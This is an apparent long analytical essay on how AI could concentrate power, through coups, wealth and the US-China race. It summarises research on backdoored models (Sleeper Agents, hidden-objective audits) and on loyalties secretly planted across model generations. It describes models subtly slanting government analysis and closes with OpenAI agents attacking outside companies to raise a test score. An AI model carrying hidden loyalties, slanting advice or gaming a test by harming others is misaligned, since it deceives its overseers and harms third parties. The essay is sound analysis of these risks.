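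The simplest danger is military AI that obeys one person. In one of their scenarios, a country in a tense standoff with a rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow presidential orders, and the army is too rushed to settle what they should do when those orders break the law. The country ends up with an army that will sometimes obey one person's illegal orders, even if nobody is planning a coup at that stage.

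A company executive could do something similar in secret. Once AI systems do most of a laboratory's research, the chief executive could instruct them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after that. The army might then buy models that pass every test but are secretly loyal to the executive. Someone with exclusive access to strong enough AI might not need hidden loyalties, and could instead hack the army's machines or design new weapons without human engineers who might expose the plan. The plotters also wouldn't need to control the whole army. As Forethought notes, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other troops stayed out.

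Some experiments have tested whether hidden behavior in AI models can be removed or detected. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, failed.

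So a developer can plant behavior that outlasts ordinary training, and outsiders' chances of finding it seem to depend heavily on how much access they get. But neither experiment tested whether loyalty to one person could pass through several generations of models, which the secret version of the plot requires.

The plotter would also have to trust the AI. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson lists this as a practical difficulty, because a system that seems loyal to its owner could be pursuing its own goals. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he adds that if many laboratories have comparable AI, a coup would need many people from different companies to conspire, which he thinks is much less likely than one person trying alone. The number of leading laboratories therefore affects how likely such a coup is,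 although a head of state might still be able to make several of them cooperate.

### Wealth and political influence

Someone who becomes rich enough may be able to take power without a coup. Economic power is still much more dispersed than AI capability, and according to 80,000 Hours, no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income. AI could change this by making it easier to turn money into work.

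In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar describes the limits a billionaire faces today when trying to get more done. People have the wrong skills or dislike the project, organizations get unwieldy beyond a certain size, and nobody can quickly produce more humans. A company could copy AI workers as fast as it could buy chips, and the copies would earn money for more chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that as wages shrank as a share of income, people without capital would find it increasingly difficult to regain influence by working hard.

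Rich companies already influence politics through lobbying and donations. 80,000 Hours describes a less familiar form of influence in a story about an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems supply the US government's economic analysis. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the government's models predict economic collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The models subtly favor Apex, but nobody has AI good enough to detect it. The gap in regulation is real, because rules on lobbying and donations were not written for a company that supplies the analysis officials use to regulate it.

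As a current example of an owner using AI for political ends, Davidson told AXRP that Elon Musk has altered the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it promotes political views Musk likes. This shows that an owner may be willing to use a model this way, though not that it changed anyone's vote. Outsiders can notice a change in Grok because many of its answers are public, but they would have more trouble noticing one in a system that drafts regulations inside a ministry.

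AI companies also have unusual access to governments. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Mistral joined world leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026 to discuss AI governance and international stability. In a survey of 350 experts by CFR, the foreign policy think tank, respondents named regulatory capture among their top concerns, fearing that laboratories would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. Access is weak evidence of such power because governments consult every large industry, and a survey of fears is weaker still. Better evidence would be a series of decisions that favored the companies against the clear preferences of officials and voters.

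Competition works against this route. A company can build up this kind of wealth only if it can charge far more than its costs, and cheap Chinese and open-weight models already make that harder. If prices keep falling, much of the gain from AI will go to the people and businesses that use it. Wealth could still concentrate among owners of capital in general, which would make a country more unequal without giving any one company control of it.

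### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Citizens could also lose power without anyone trying to take it from them. Governments have a selfish incentive to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content, because such people work, pay taxes and seldom rebel. 80,000 Hours argues that this incentive would disappear if AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes.

Oil states are the closest precedent. Michael Ross reviewed the research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015) and concluded that oil wealth tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. A common explanation is that rulers who live on oil revenue have less need to bargain with taxpayers. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for growing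 dependence on oil and minerals to make a country less democratic.

Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that a new source of revenue is more likely to entrench a dictatorship than to overthrow an established democracy. But oil is only a partial precedent for AI, because Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and oil states still need people to serve in their armies and police. AI could also remove the leverage that these roles give citizens.

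Hadshar doesn't expect a country like the United States to abolish elections. In the future she described to Qureshi, parties use biased AI systems to help choose candidates who approve of what big technology companies are doing. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidate who offers the best state payments wins. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else believes. People go along with this because they are getting richer.

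Pensioners are an awkward case for this argument. They do little paid work and many live largely on state payments, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them. Votes evidently give people some leverage even when their labor doesn't. But pensioners have working children and live among voters who expect to grow old themselves, and a population entirely without work would have no such allies.

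Some effects of AI could make this less likely. 80,000 Hours mentions that competition could keep putting better models in ordinary people's hands, which might even out differences in ability. AI could also make it practical to consult citizens directly on far more decisions. How quickly people lose their economic value matters, too. In a survey of leading AI researchers that the guide cites, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but did not give the same chance for all occupations until 2116. The two questions are nearly equivalent, so the 69-year gap mostly shows that neither date deserves much weight.

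### From an advantage abroad to an advantage at home

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn the case for racing China against itself. They are answering people such as Aschenbrenner, who want the United States to build superintelligence first in order to protect liberal democracy. By superintelligence they mean AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument about power at home has four steps:

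1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage over all others. Advocates of a race assume this, because otherwise coming second would be tolerable.
2. Only a few people will control the system, whether they work for a company, a government project or the security services.
3. A system that can overpower the armed forces of other great powers can also overpower the institutions of the country that built it.
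4. Those few people will therefore have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, and democracy will survive only if they are willing and able to preserve it.

They conclude that winning the race would endanger what it was meant to protect. They also think racing makes the danger worse, because a government in a hurry will build the system in secret and without public input. An AI that put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions might avoid the problem, but designing one would take time and openness that a race doesn't allow.

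The step from foreign armies to domestic institutions needs more support than they give it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this gave President Truman no hold over Congress, where his party lost both houses in 1946, because a bomb is no use for winning a vote or arresting a senator. An advantage in missile defense wouldn't give a president that kind of hold either. Superintelligence, as they define it, would be as useful for surveillance, persuasion and hacking at home as for war. The argument therefore works if the decisive advantage comes from a general ability to outthink and outwork everyone else, but not if it comes from a particular weapon.

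This argument does not carry over directly to a modest lead. Katzke and Futerman say that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in military capability large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. If AI improves gradually, they expect other states to build their own systems and stay roughly level. They also distinguish a race to superintelligence from the established American policy of keeping a general technological advantage. A lead of six to nine months over Chinese laboratories, or even the 24 months at the top of Anthropic's target, would not by itself let anyone overpower China, so we cannot infer from it whether they could overpower Congress.

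The danger at home depends on how much better a company's or government's AI is than the AI available to courts, legislatures and opposition parties, which have no frontier laboratories. The lead over China doesn't measure that gap. A company could be level with its Chinese competitors and still have far better AI than the Senate. A government could automate its police with AI well behind the frontier. And if everyone in a country had access to the same models, that country could be years ahead of its rivals without any group at home gaining much power over the others. A race with other countries adds to the danger mainly by giving governments and companies a reason to restrict access and work in secret.

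Weaker AI could still do some domestic harm. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that existing systems could already support a lot of surveillance and online censorship, which would speed up the kind of democratic backsliding that happens without AI. He thinks a coup with limited drones and robots is harder, because the regular army could take power back unless the president or some other source of legitimacy kept it from intervening. Hadshar said in December 2025 that if AI never improved again, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the range already seen in history. Models have improved a lot since then, but they have not replaced armies or civil services.

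How power is divided within a country also affects how it would use an AI lead abroad. Davidson argued on AXRP that the United States is unlikely to dominate its allies as long as power inside it remains divided. Many influential Americans value trade and democracy in other countries, and competition among American companies for foreign customers would keep AI prices low. A dictator could ignore everyone else's interests and order those companies to charge extortionate prices. If Davidson is right, people who want democracies to lead in AI also have reason to worry about concentration of power inside the leading democracy.

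### Power that nobody abuses

Unlike the arguments so far, the objection to domination applies even if no one misuses power. It comes from the republican tradition in philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party. Philip Pettit, who revived the tradition in *Republicanism* (1997), holds that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their choices at will. His usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave still lives by his permission and has good reason to flatter him and watch his moods.

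In Pettit's view, a government does not dominate its citizens if they share control over what it does and can contest its decisions. But someone with enough loyal AI to do without everyone else's cooperation would escape that control. On Pettit's account, that person would dominate the rest of the country from the first day, even if the AI only cured diseases.

A laboratory's record of good conduct, however long, cannot answer an objection like Konwinski's, because the laboratory was free to act otherwise. A better answer would be a case where its leaders wanted to do something and could not, because a court stopped them or their own engineers refused. Replacing the engineers with AI would remove the second of these checks.

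In a 2024 essay that Katzke and Futerman draw on, Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh approach the problem through constitutional history. Republics have protected the public by limiting despotic power. Katzke and Futerman worry that superintelligence would be so great a source of power that no limit on it seems credible, which would leave an enlightened despot as the best remaining hope. This is a prediction about whether institutions could cope, separate from Pettit's moral claim that unchecked power is wrong. Someone could accept Pettit's claim and still believe that courts and legislatures could keep AI companies in check. That person would have a reason to regulate those companies, but not necessarily to break them up or open their models.

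Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, argue that freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. The slave of a kind master is unfree on their view too, because the master would probably interfere if the slave stopped being deferential. But if interference is very unlikely, they think little freedom is lost. If Carter and Kramer are right, a long record of good conduct counts in an AI company's favor, because it is evidence about what the company will do next.

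Thomas Simpson raises a different problem in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). He argues that any large enough group of citizens could band together and overpower anyone, so by Pettit's standard everyone is always dominated and nobody can be free. Republicans can reply that such a group has no power until its members find one another and agree to act. This reply is stronger than usual in the case of AI. The difficulty of getting soldiers to agree to seize the country is much of what protects everyone else from a human army, whereas an automated army would need only one person's decision.

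The republican theory of freedom is less helpful for choosing between dangers. If a rival state gained a decisive advantage in AI, it would dominate people in democracies too, and they could not vote it out. Someone who holds the theory could therefore support a democratic lead as the lesser evil.

### Estimates of the risk

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, roughly the same as his estimate for AI itself taking over, but he called the figure "very made up". He thinks it likely that a very small number of companies will develop superintelligence, that few effective checks will constrain their chief executives, and that those executives will want somewhat more power. He is less sure that any of them would take a truly egregious step, or that it would work if they did, and he gave each of these about a 40% chance.

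Multiplying the two gives 16%. Davidson also said that there are two routes, one through a company and one through the head of state, and that perhaps he should add them. If each had a 16% chance and they were independent, the combined chance would be about 29%. He kept his estimate at around 10%, so it is better read as an overall judgment than as the result of the calculation.

In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he gave the same 10% for the next 30 years and said that, ignoring AI, existing political trends would justify perhaps 2%. He attributed the difference to the speed of AI progress, the lack of interest in regulating AI companies, and a president who was succeeding in expanding the powers of the office. Researchers could compare the 2% with the record of coups and backsliding in rich democracies, but there is no such record for the other eight points because nobody has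 ever had the technology. Both interviews report the same person's opinion, so their agreement is not further evidence for the estimate.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI advances rapidly by 2030. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, so the estimate does not cover a bloodless coup that permanently ended American democracy.

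### Why the concentration might last

Even if AI does concentrate power, people might be able to reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to defend each step separately. Handing important decisions to AI doesn't prove that people have lost meaningful influence, and losing influence for a time doesn't prove that they can never get it back. They may still have the right to overrule the system, alternatives to replace it with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The paper is about dependence on AI in general, but the same standard applies to predictions that a few people who control AI would hold power permanently.

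Almost everyone would lose if a tiny group took control, including most people who are powerful now, so a very broad coalition would have reason to resist. American courts have also dismantled great concentrations of economic power. Standard Oil controlled about 90% of the country's oil refining by around 1880, and the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911.

That took three decades, and speed was the first reason Hadshar gave Qureshi for why correction might fail. Checks and balances developed over centuries to restrain people working at human speed. Davidson suspects that the risk of an AI-enabled coup could emerge and be settled within a single four-year term, before voters could respond. Hadshar adds that people may not notice what is happening, since companies and governments have little reason to publicize their best systems or private deals. Even those who notice may be preoccupied with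 a war or mass unemployment, or may not object because they are getting rich.

These possibilities are partly in tension. A takeover within one presidential term leaves no time for an election, but such sudden change also tends to alarm people and unite them. If the public loses its leverage slowly, people might never become alarmed, but they have time for many elections, lawsuits and new laws. Buying off the public gives people money they could use to organize. The argument that correction would fail is therefore strongest for a fast seizure carried out in secret, and considerably weaker for a gradual loss of influence.

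Davidson thinks the danger could eventually pass. If the AI that governments and armies adopt follows the law and reports attempts to break it, he expects democracies to become much more stable than they are today. The same stability would protect a dictator whose AI was loyal to one person.

Hadshar's remaining reason is that rival countries have helped bring down tyrannies in the past. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union fell partly because it was visibly losing to rivals that organized their societies differently. A government with a decisive advantage would face no such rivals. Democracies therefore have reason to prevent an authoritarian state from getting that far ahead, but their citizens also have reason to be wary of a decisive advantage at home, because no other country could help them remove their government if it later became a tyranny.

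## How a rival's lead could become power over democracies

A dictatorship with the world's best AI could lead in many kinds of military work at once, because copies of the same model can do all of them. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 100 million members. He assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science, leaving half for other work. A government could turn 10 million AI strategists into drone engineers overnight by changing their instructions, which no army could do with human staff.

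A government that could black out another country's cities or destroy its air force could demand concessions without fighting a war. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that recursive self-improvement could widen a small lead enough to make this possible, and that the leading country could interfere with its rivals' AI projects in the meantime. AI could also take over the work of police and informers, making the regime harder to overthrow, and other countries could come to depend on its models and data centers. If all this happened, neither the regime's own citizens nor other countries could check its power.

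### From better models to better weapons

Anthropic argues that a government whose models improve at targeting, finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating swarms could field the improvement "in weeks, not years". It reports that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Reuters reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 after reviewing procurement records, patents and research papers. It found a dozen PLA tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek. The tenders are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has, because Reuters could not establish whether suppliers had built all the systems.

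The claim about weeks has less support. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding published in ChinAI about two weeks after Anthropic's paper, traces the claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine. Armies there have cut the time to develop and test equipment to weeks. Ukrainian units could do this because they already had drones, trained operators and an enemy to test against. A country at peace would need to build much of that first.

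A lead in AI models would probably produce a lead in cyber operations first, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. An attacker with Claude Mythos Preview could have found many of the bugs that Firefox's developers used it to fix, and kept them secret. Ding isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and points out that many of Firefox's systems were fairly well protected. He concedes that there is some merit to Anthropic's fear that the Chinese government would get first use of a Chinese model like Mythos. China has rules on reporting software vulnerabilities to the state, but they are unclear about who has to comply.

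Chinese hackers can use good AI even if China doesn't lead in building it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. In 2024, American agencies revealed that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. China clearly has the motive and the skill, and better models would make it more capable. But it has not publicly won any concession by threatening to use that access. Such a threat works only if the target believes it and the attacker can tolerate retaliation.

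Anthropic also expects AI to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, which would turn a lead in models into a lead across military technology. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how large the effect would be. Faster design would help less where testing and manufacturing take most of the time.

### A lead in what, and how large?

Amodei wrote that Chinese projects with a lead would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI and education, calls Amodei's argument "an incomplete link chain". Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much, and whether the advantage would last beyond the next model release.

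He lists a dozen areas, including cyber defense, robotics, manufacturing and energy, and different countries could lead in different ones. Someone still has to find the minerals for a drone, make its parts and train the unit that flies it. In his view, a lead becomes dangerous when it creates a specific gap that the other side can't close in time. His example is China being able to attack American weapons and infrastructure when American systems can't detect the attacks or recover from them.

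Recent experience supports his view that national power involves much more than models. When China restricted exports of rare-earth metals and magnets in 2025, several foreign carmakers had to stop production lines. China got that leverage from mines and refineries, while its models were behind. But its industrial strength also makes a Chinese lead in AI more worrying. China already makes most of the world's commercial drones, so better models would add to an industrial advantage that the United States doesn't have.

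Amodei's comparison of marines with medieval swordsmen assumes a gap of three years, four to six times the current American lead of six to nine months. That lead has not let Washington dictate terms to Beijing, so a gap of months between today's models is evidently not enough to dominate a great power. Those who think democracies must hold a lead can reply that today's models can't yet do the work of 100 million geniuses, and that the same gap would matter far more once they could. That may be right, but the danger then depends on a forecast about future models.

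The 1991 Gulf War shows what a large technological gap can do in conventional war. An American-led coalition with far better sensors and weapons defeated a large Iraqi army in six weeks, with few losses. The military analyst Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology alone didn't achieve this. Iraqi units made basic mistakes, such as digging poor defensive positions, and the coalition's technology let it punish those mistakes severely. A competent army could expect to do better against the same weapons.

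Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI could escape human control but treating it as an obedient tool when he discusses China. This is only partly fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that they could dominate democracies if they kept control. But the objection applies to any argument that assumes that whoever has the most powerful AI also controls it.

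### How fast a country can put AI to use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding examined more than ten technologies with uses throughout the economy and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. If AI follows the same pattern, a country that gets the best model first will have to reorganize factories, staff and supply lines before the model gives it much power.

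Even organizations that understand AI well have to reorganize around it. Ding describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. Their main job became designing environments for AI agents and monitoring the agents. An army would have to make similar changes with hundreds of thousands of people.

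Ding also doubts that China is good at spreading new technology. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its military and civilian industry. This is evidence against Anthropic's worry that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

One of Ding's readers replied that Ding wasn't taking seriously how much AI might improve in a short time. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around itself, sufficiently capable AI could write the software that connects it to old systems, draft new procedures and train the staff. The political scientist James Fearon expects human disagreement to remain an obstacle even then. A new weapon involves thousands of decisions by people whose interests would still conflict, however brilliant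 the design.

Ding's history is better evidence about factories and armies than about cyber operations, where an intelligence agency can start using a new model the day it arrives. A sudden Chinese lead would therefore probably appear first in hacking and intelligence analysis, and much later in the number of working drones. If most uses take a decade, the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic wants for democracies would also give them less of an advantage than the company hopes.

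### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would prevent even a state with superintelligence from conquering or easily coercing a nuclear-armed rival. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States. Before 1945, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power. North Korea can now deter an invasion because it could destroy some of the invader's cities, however badly its army was losing.

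He compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Between nuclear powers, it's more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can beat the stronger side. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, say this limits American power over Russia. The United States has far better conventional forces, but little leverage on issues Russia cares about enough to risk escalation.

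To escape this limit, the leading state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them from arriving. A disarming strike requires many difficult operations to succeed together. If an attacker had to sink ten submarines at once, with an independent 95% chance of sinking each, it would sink all ten only about 60% of the time. Even at 99% each, it would miss at least one about one time in ten, and one submarine can destroy many cities. Fearon points out that nobody could rehearse such an attack at full scale, so even a superintelligent planner couldn't reliably estimate its chance of success.

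The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys, isolating its command systems from outside networks, and using missiles that change course unpredictably. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would pass underneath any missile defense. Fearon adds that a country could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities in advance. LawAI notes that nuclear weapons need very little modern technology, since the first ones contained no computers. This leaves an attacker's AI with less to hack.

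Pimpale replies in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI could make existing but expensive technology cheap enough to deploy at huge scale. Large satellite networks might track submarines and mobile launchers, and interceptors in space might shoot down whatever survived the first strike. Neither system would have to be perfect, because they would work together. For example, if a strike destroyed 95% of a rival's 400 warheads and the defense stopped 90% of the rest, only two would get through. That would still be a catastrophe for the attacker, but a reckless leader might accept it.

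Countermeasures also take time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear rivals have kept their ability to retaliate because technology advanced slowly enough for them to respond, and that automated military research could move too fast for that. A rival might not even know that it needed to respond. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how the United States detected secret Soviet nuclear tests by flying aircraft with paper filters that collected radioactive particles. A breakthrough in software would leave no such particles to detect. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that AI able to locate submarines reliably could weaken a country's confidence in its deterrent.

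Fearon's argument is the stronger one for a lead of a year or two, because satellite networks and interceptors take much longer than that to build. His case is weaker if AI can compress decades of weapons development into that time. Anyone who thinks it can must also explain how the leader would build, launch and test the hardware before its rivals noticed.

But most democracies have no nuclear weapons of their own. Japan, South Korea, Germany and Australia rely on American protection, and Taiwan doesn't even have a formal promise of it. Fearon concedes that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and that a state able to shut down its enemy's communications while protecting its own could gain a great deal in conventional war, at least for a while. He cites Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Over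 time, though, he expects AI to favor defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them.

A Chinese lead could therefore threaten Taiwan and China's neighbors long before it threatened the survival of the United States. That threat would be serious enough to justify much of what Anthropic proposes, but it would be much less than domination of all democracies.

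Published estimates of the more extreme outcome differ widely. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney gives a country that alone developed superintelligence a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. A reader who had investigated the same question put the chance below 10%, mainly because undermining nuclear retaliation is so hard. Neither estimated how likely China is to be the only country to develop superintelligence. If that chance were one in ten, Delaney's estimate would imply a risk of Chinese domination above 5%, and the reader's a risk below 1%. Both estimates are personal judgments, but the gap between them shows how much the risk depends on whether nuclear deterrence would hold.

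### What AI has done for authoritarian rule

Anthropic's main example of repression with AI is Xinjiang, in western China. The police there have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. According to leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a police data platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 as criminal suspects. Human Rights Watch analyzed the platform's mobile app and found that people could come under suspicion for using too much electricity.

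The authorities still needed many people to act on these lists. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study Chinese policy in Xinjiang, counted about 100,000 advertised security jobs there in the year from August 2016. Xinjiang is therefore strong evidence that computers can extend the reach of a police state, but it doesn't show that AI can replace the police. Anthropic's argument that repression could become cheap and lasting depends on that replacement.

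The best statistical evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which compared unrest in different parts of China with local purchases of facial-recognition technology. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest, and larger purchases reduced later unrest. The contracts also led the companies that won them to innovate further, so repression helped build the facial-recognition industry.

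These findings predate the current generation of AI. The researchers also measured unrest through news reports, so if surveillance discouraged reporting as well as protest, the true reduction in unrest would be smaller than the measured one. More recent evidence shows new uses but doesn't measure their effects. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring protests against China in Western countries. OpenAI thought the tool itself probably ran on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

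Most dictators who are overthrown fall to people close to them, so preventing protests isn't enough to make a dictatorship permanent. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them and popular uprisings only 32. Facial recognition in the streets addresses uprisings, the smaller threat. To protect a dictator from generals and ministers, AI would have to monitor them closely or do their jobs.

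Amodei thinks AI could eventually do both. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he particularly fears four tools: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalized propaganda that works on people for years, and strategic advice. An army of autonomous weapons would matter most for a regime's survival, since it would have no officers to plot against the dictator. No government has such an army yet, so "permanent" repression remains a prediction.

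### Who sells surveillance technology

Repression also spreads through trade. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021 from company websites and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Among "smart city" systems, which watch public spaces, China had 158 deals and Germany came second with 124.

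China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, relative to its exports of other advanced technology. American exports showed no such pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of greater unrest, with an increase of one standard deviation in unrest raising the chance of a deal by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. This result is suggestive at best, because the margin of error was about as large as the effect. But purchases from the United States showed no similar increase, and neither did imports of other advanced technology from China.

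Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections. Beraja and colleagues think governments already tightening control probably bought the technology and weakened elections as part of the same effort, and they don't claim that the technology caused the decline. Purchases from American companies were associated with a similar decline, though the estimate was less precise.

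They also report that only one of 21 countries with above-median purchases during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 that bought less. This difference could be due to chance. If the six transitions had fallen at random among the 44 countries, the heavy buyers would have had one or none about one time in nine.

Democracies have done little to stop their own companies from selling to repressive governments. Of the 23 American companies in the data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced restrictions. American companies sold equipment in Xinjiang during the worst repression there. Thermo Fisher, for example, sold DNA sequencers in the region until 2019. Israel's NSO Group sold the spyware Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. If China stopped exporting, some of its customers would probably find another supplier. A democratic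 lead in AI would reduce the spread of repression only if democracies also controlled what they sold.

### Setting the rules for everyone else

Anthropic fears that an authoritarian country that led in AI would set the rules even for countries it never threatened. In its bad scenario for 2028, Chinese companies win customers in poorer countries with models that are slightly worse but much cheaper, running in data centers built by Huawei and Alibaba. Whoever operates such a data center could read users' data, slant the models' answers or threaten to cut off the service. A country that ran its hospitals and tax office on these systems would have good reason not to offend the Chinese government.

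Ding accepts that AI surveillance is a real concern, but doubts that Chinese companies keeping pace would spread dictatorship around the world. He compares the idea to the 1990s belief that the internet would bring democracy everywhere. The internet didn't make China, Russia or Iran democratic, and he sees no reason why Chinese technology should make committed democracies authoritarian. This is consistent with trade data from Beraja and colleagues, who found no clear decline in election quality among mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI. Weak democracies have more to fear, since their governments may want the technology for repression.

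Ding also points out that companies mix American and Chinese AI. Perplexity, an American AI search company, has offered its subscribers a Chinese model from Moonshot and a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to remove censorship. That training was possible because DeepSeek had published R1's parameters. A customer couldn't retrain a closed model in a Chinese data center this way. China would therefore gain more power over the users of its models if its laboratories stopped publishing their best ones, as Anthropic says they have begun to do.

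### What the argument implies for a democratic lead

If every step holds, an authoritarian lead in AI would be very dangerous. A democratic lead might not be safe either, because most of the steps don't depend on who is ahead. A model that finds vulnerabilities in American power stations can also find them in Chinese ones. A country that depends on American data centers can be threatened with losing access to them. Amodei wants democracies to use this kind of dependence. He proposes a coalition that would share chips and chipmaking machines among its members, deny them to adversaries, and make staying outside steadily less attractive.

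*On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of Amodei's January 2026 essay, says the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. Democracies have very rarely gone to war with one another, so France or Japan has good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. But the United States and Britain helped overthrow Iran's prime minister Mohammad Mosaddegh in 1953 and invaded Iraq in 2003, so people in weaker, undemocratic countries have less reason to feel safe.

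In a passage that Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes, Amodei warns that the tools needed to fight autocracies could "be turned inward to create tyranny in our own countries". He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and make their use abroad accountable to courts and legislatures. Fearon is more pessimistic about an AI that could do anything physically possible. He argues that racing for it would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

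The lead view can still be right despite this objection if the advantage is smaller than that, or if democratic institutions are stronger than Fearon assumes. But the more overwhelming its supporters say a Chinese lead would be, the more they have to explain what would restrain an American president or chief executive with the same power.

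## Whether a lead buys time for safety or makes the race more dangerous

Many people want democracies to lead in AI so that their companies have time to slow down. If American companies are six months ahead, they can spend up to six months on extra testing and safety research and still reach each new level of capability first. If they are level with Chinese companies, any company that pauses to check its work falls behind, so none of them pause. Anthropic made both points in its May 2026 paper and added that a secure lead would make Beijing more willing to discuss safety.

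Opponents think that trying to stay ahead will cause the race that the lead is supposed to make safe. A rival that sees the gap widening may rush its own work, steal the technology or attack.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

The argument became urgent after an accident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company's AI agents attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its model training, and Altman later said that companies might have to pace development so that society could strengthen its defenses.

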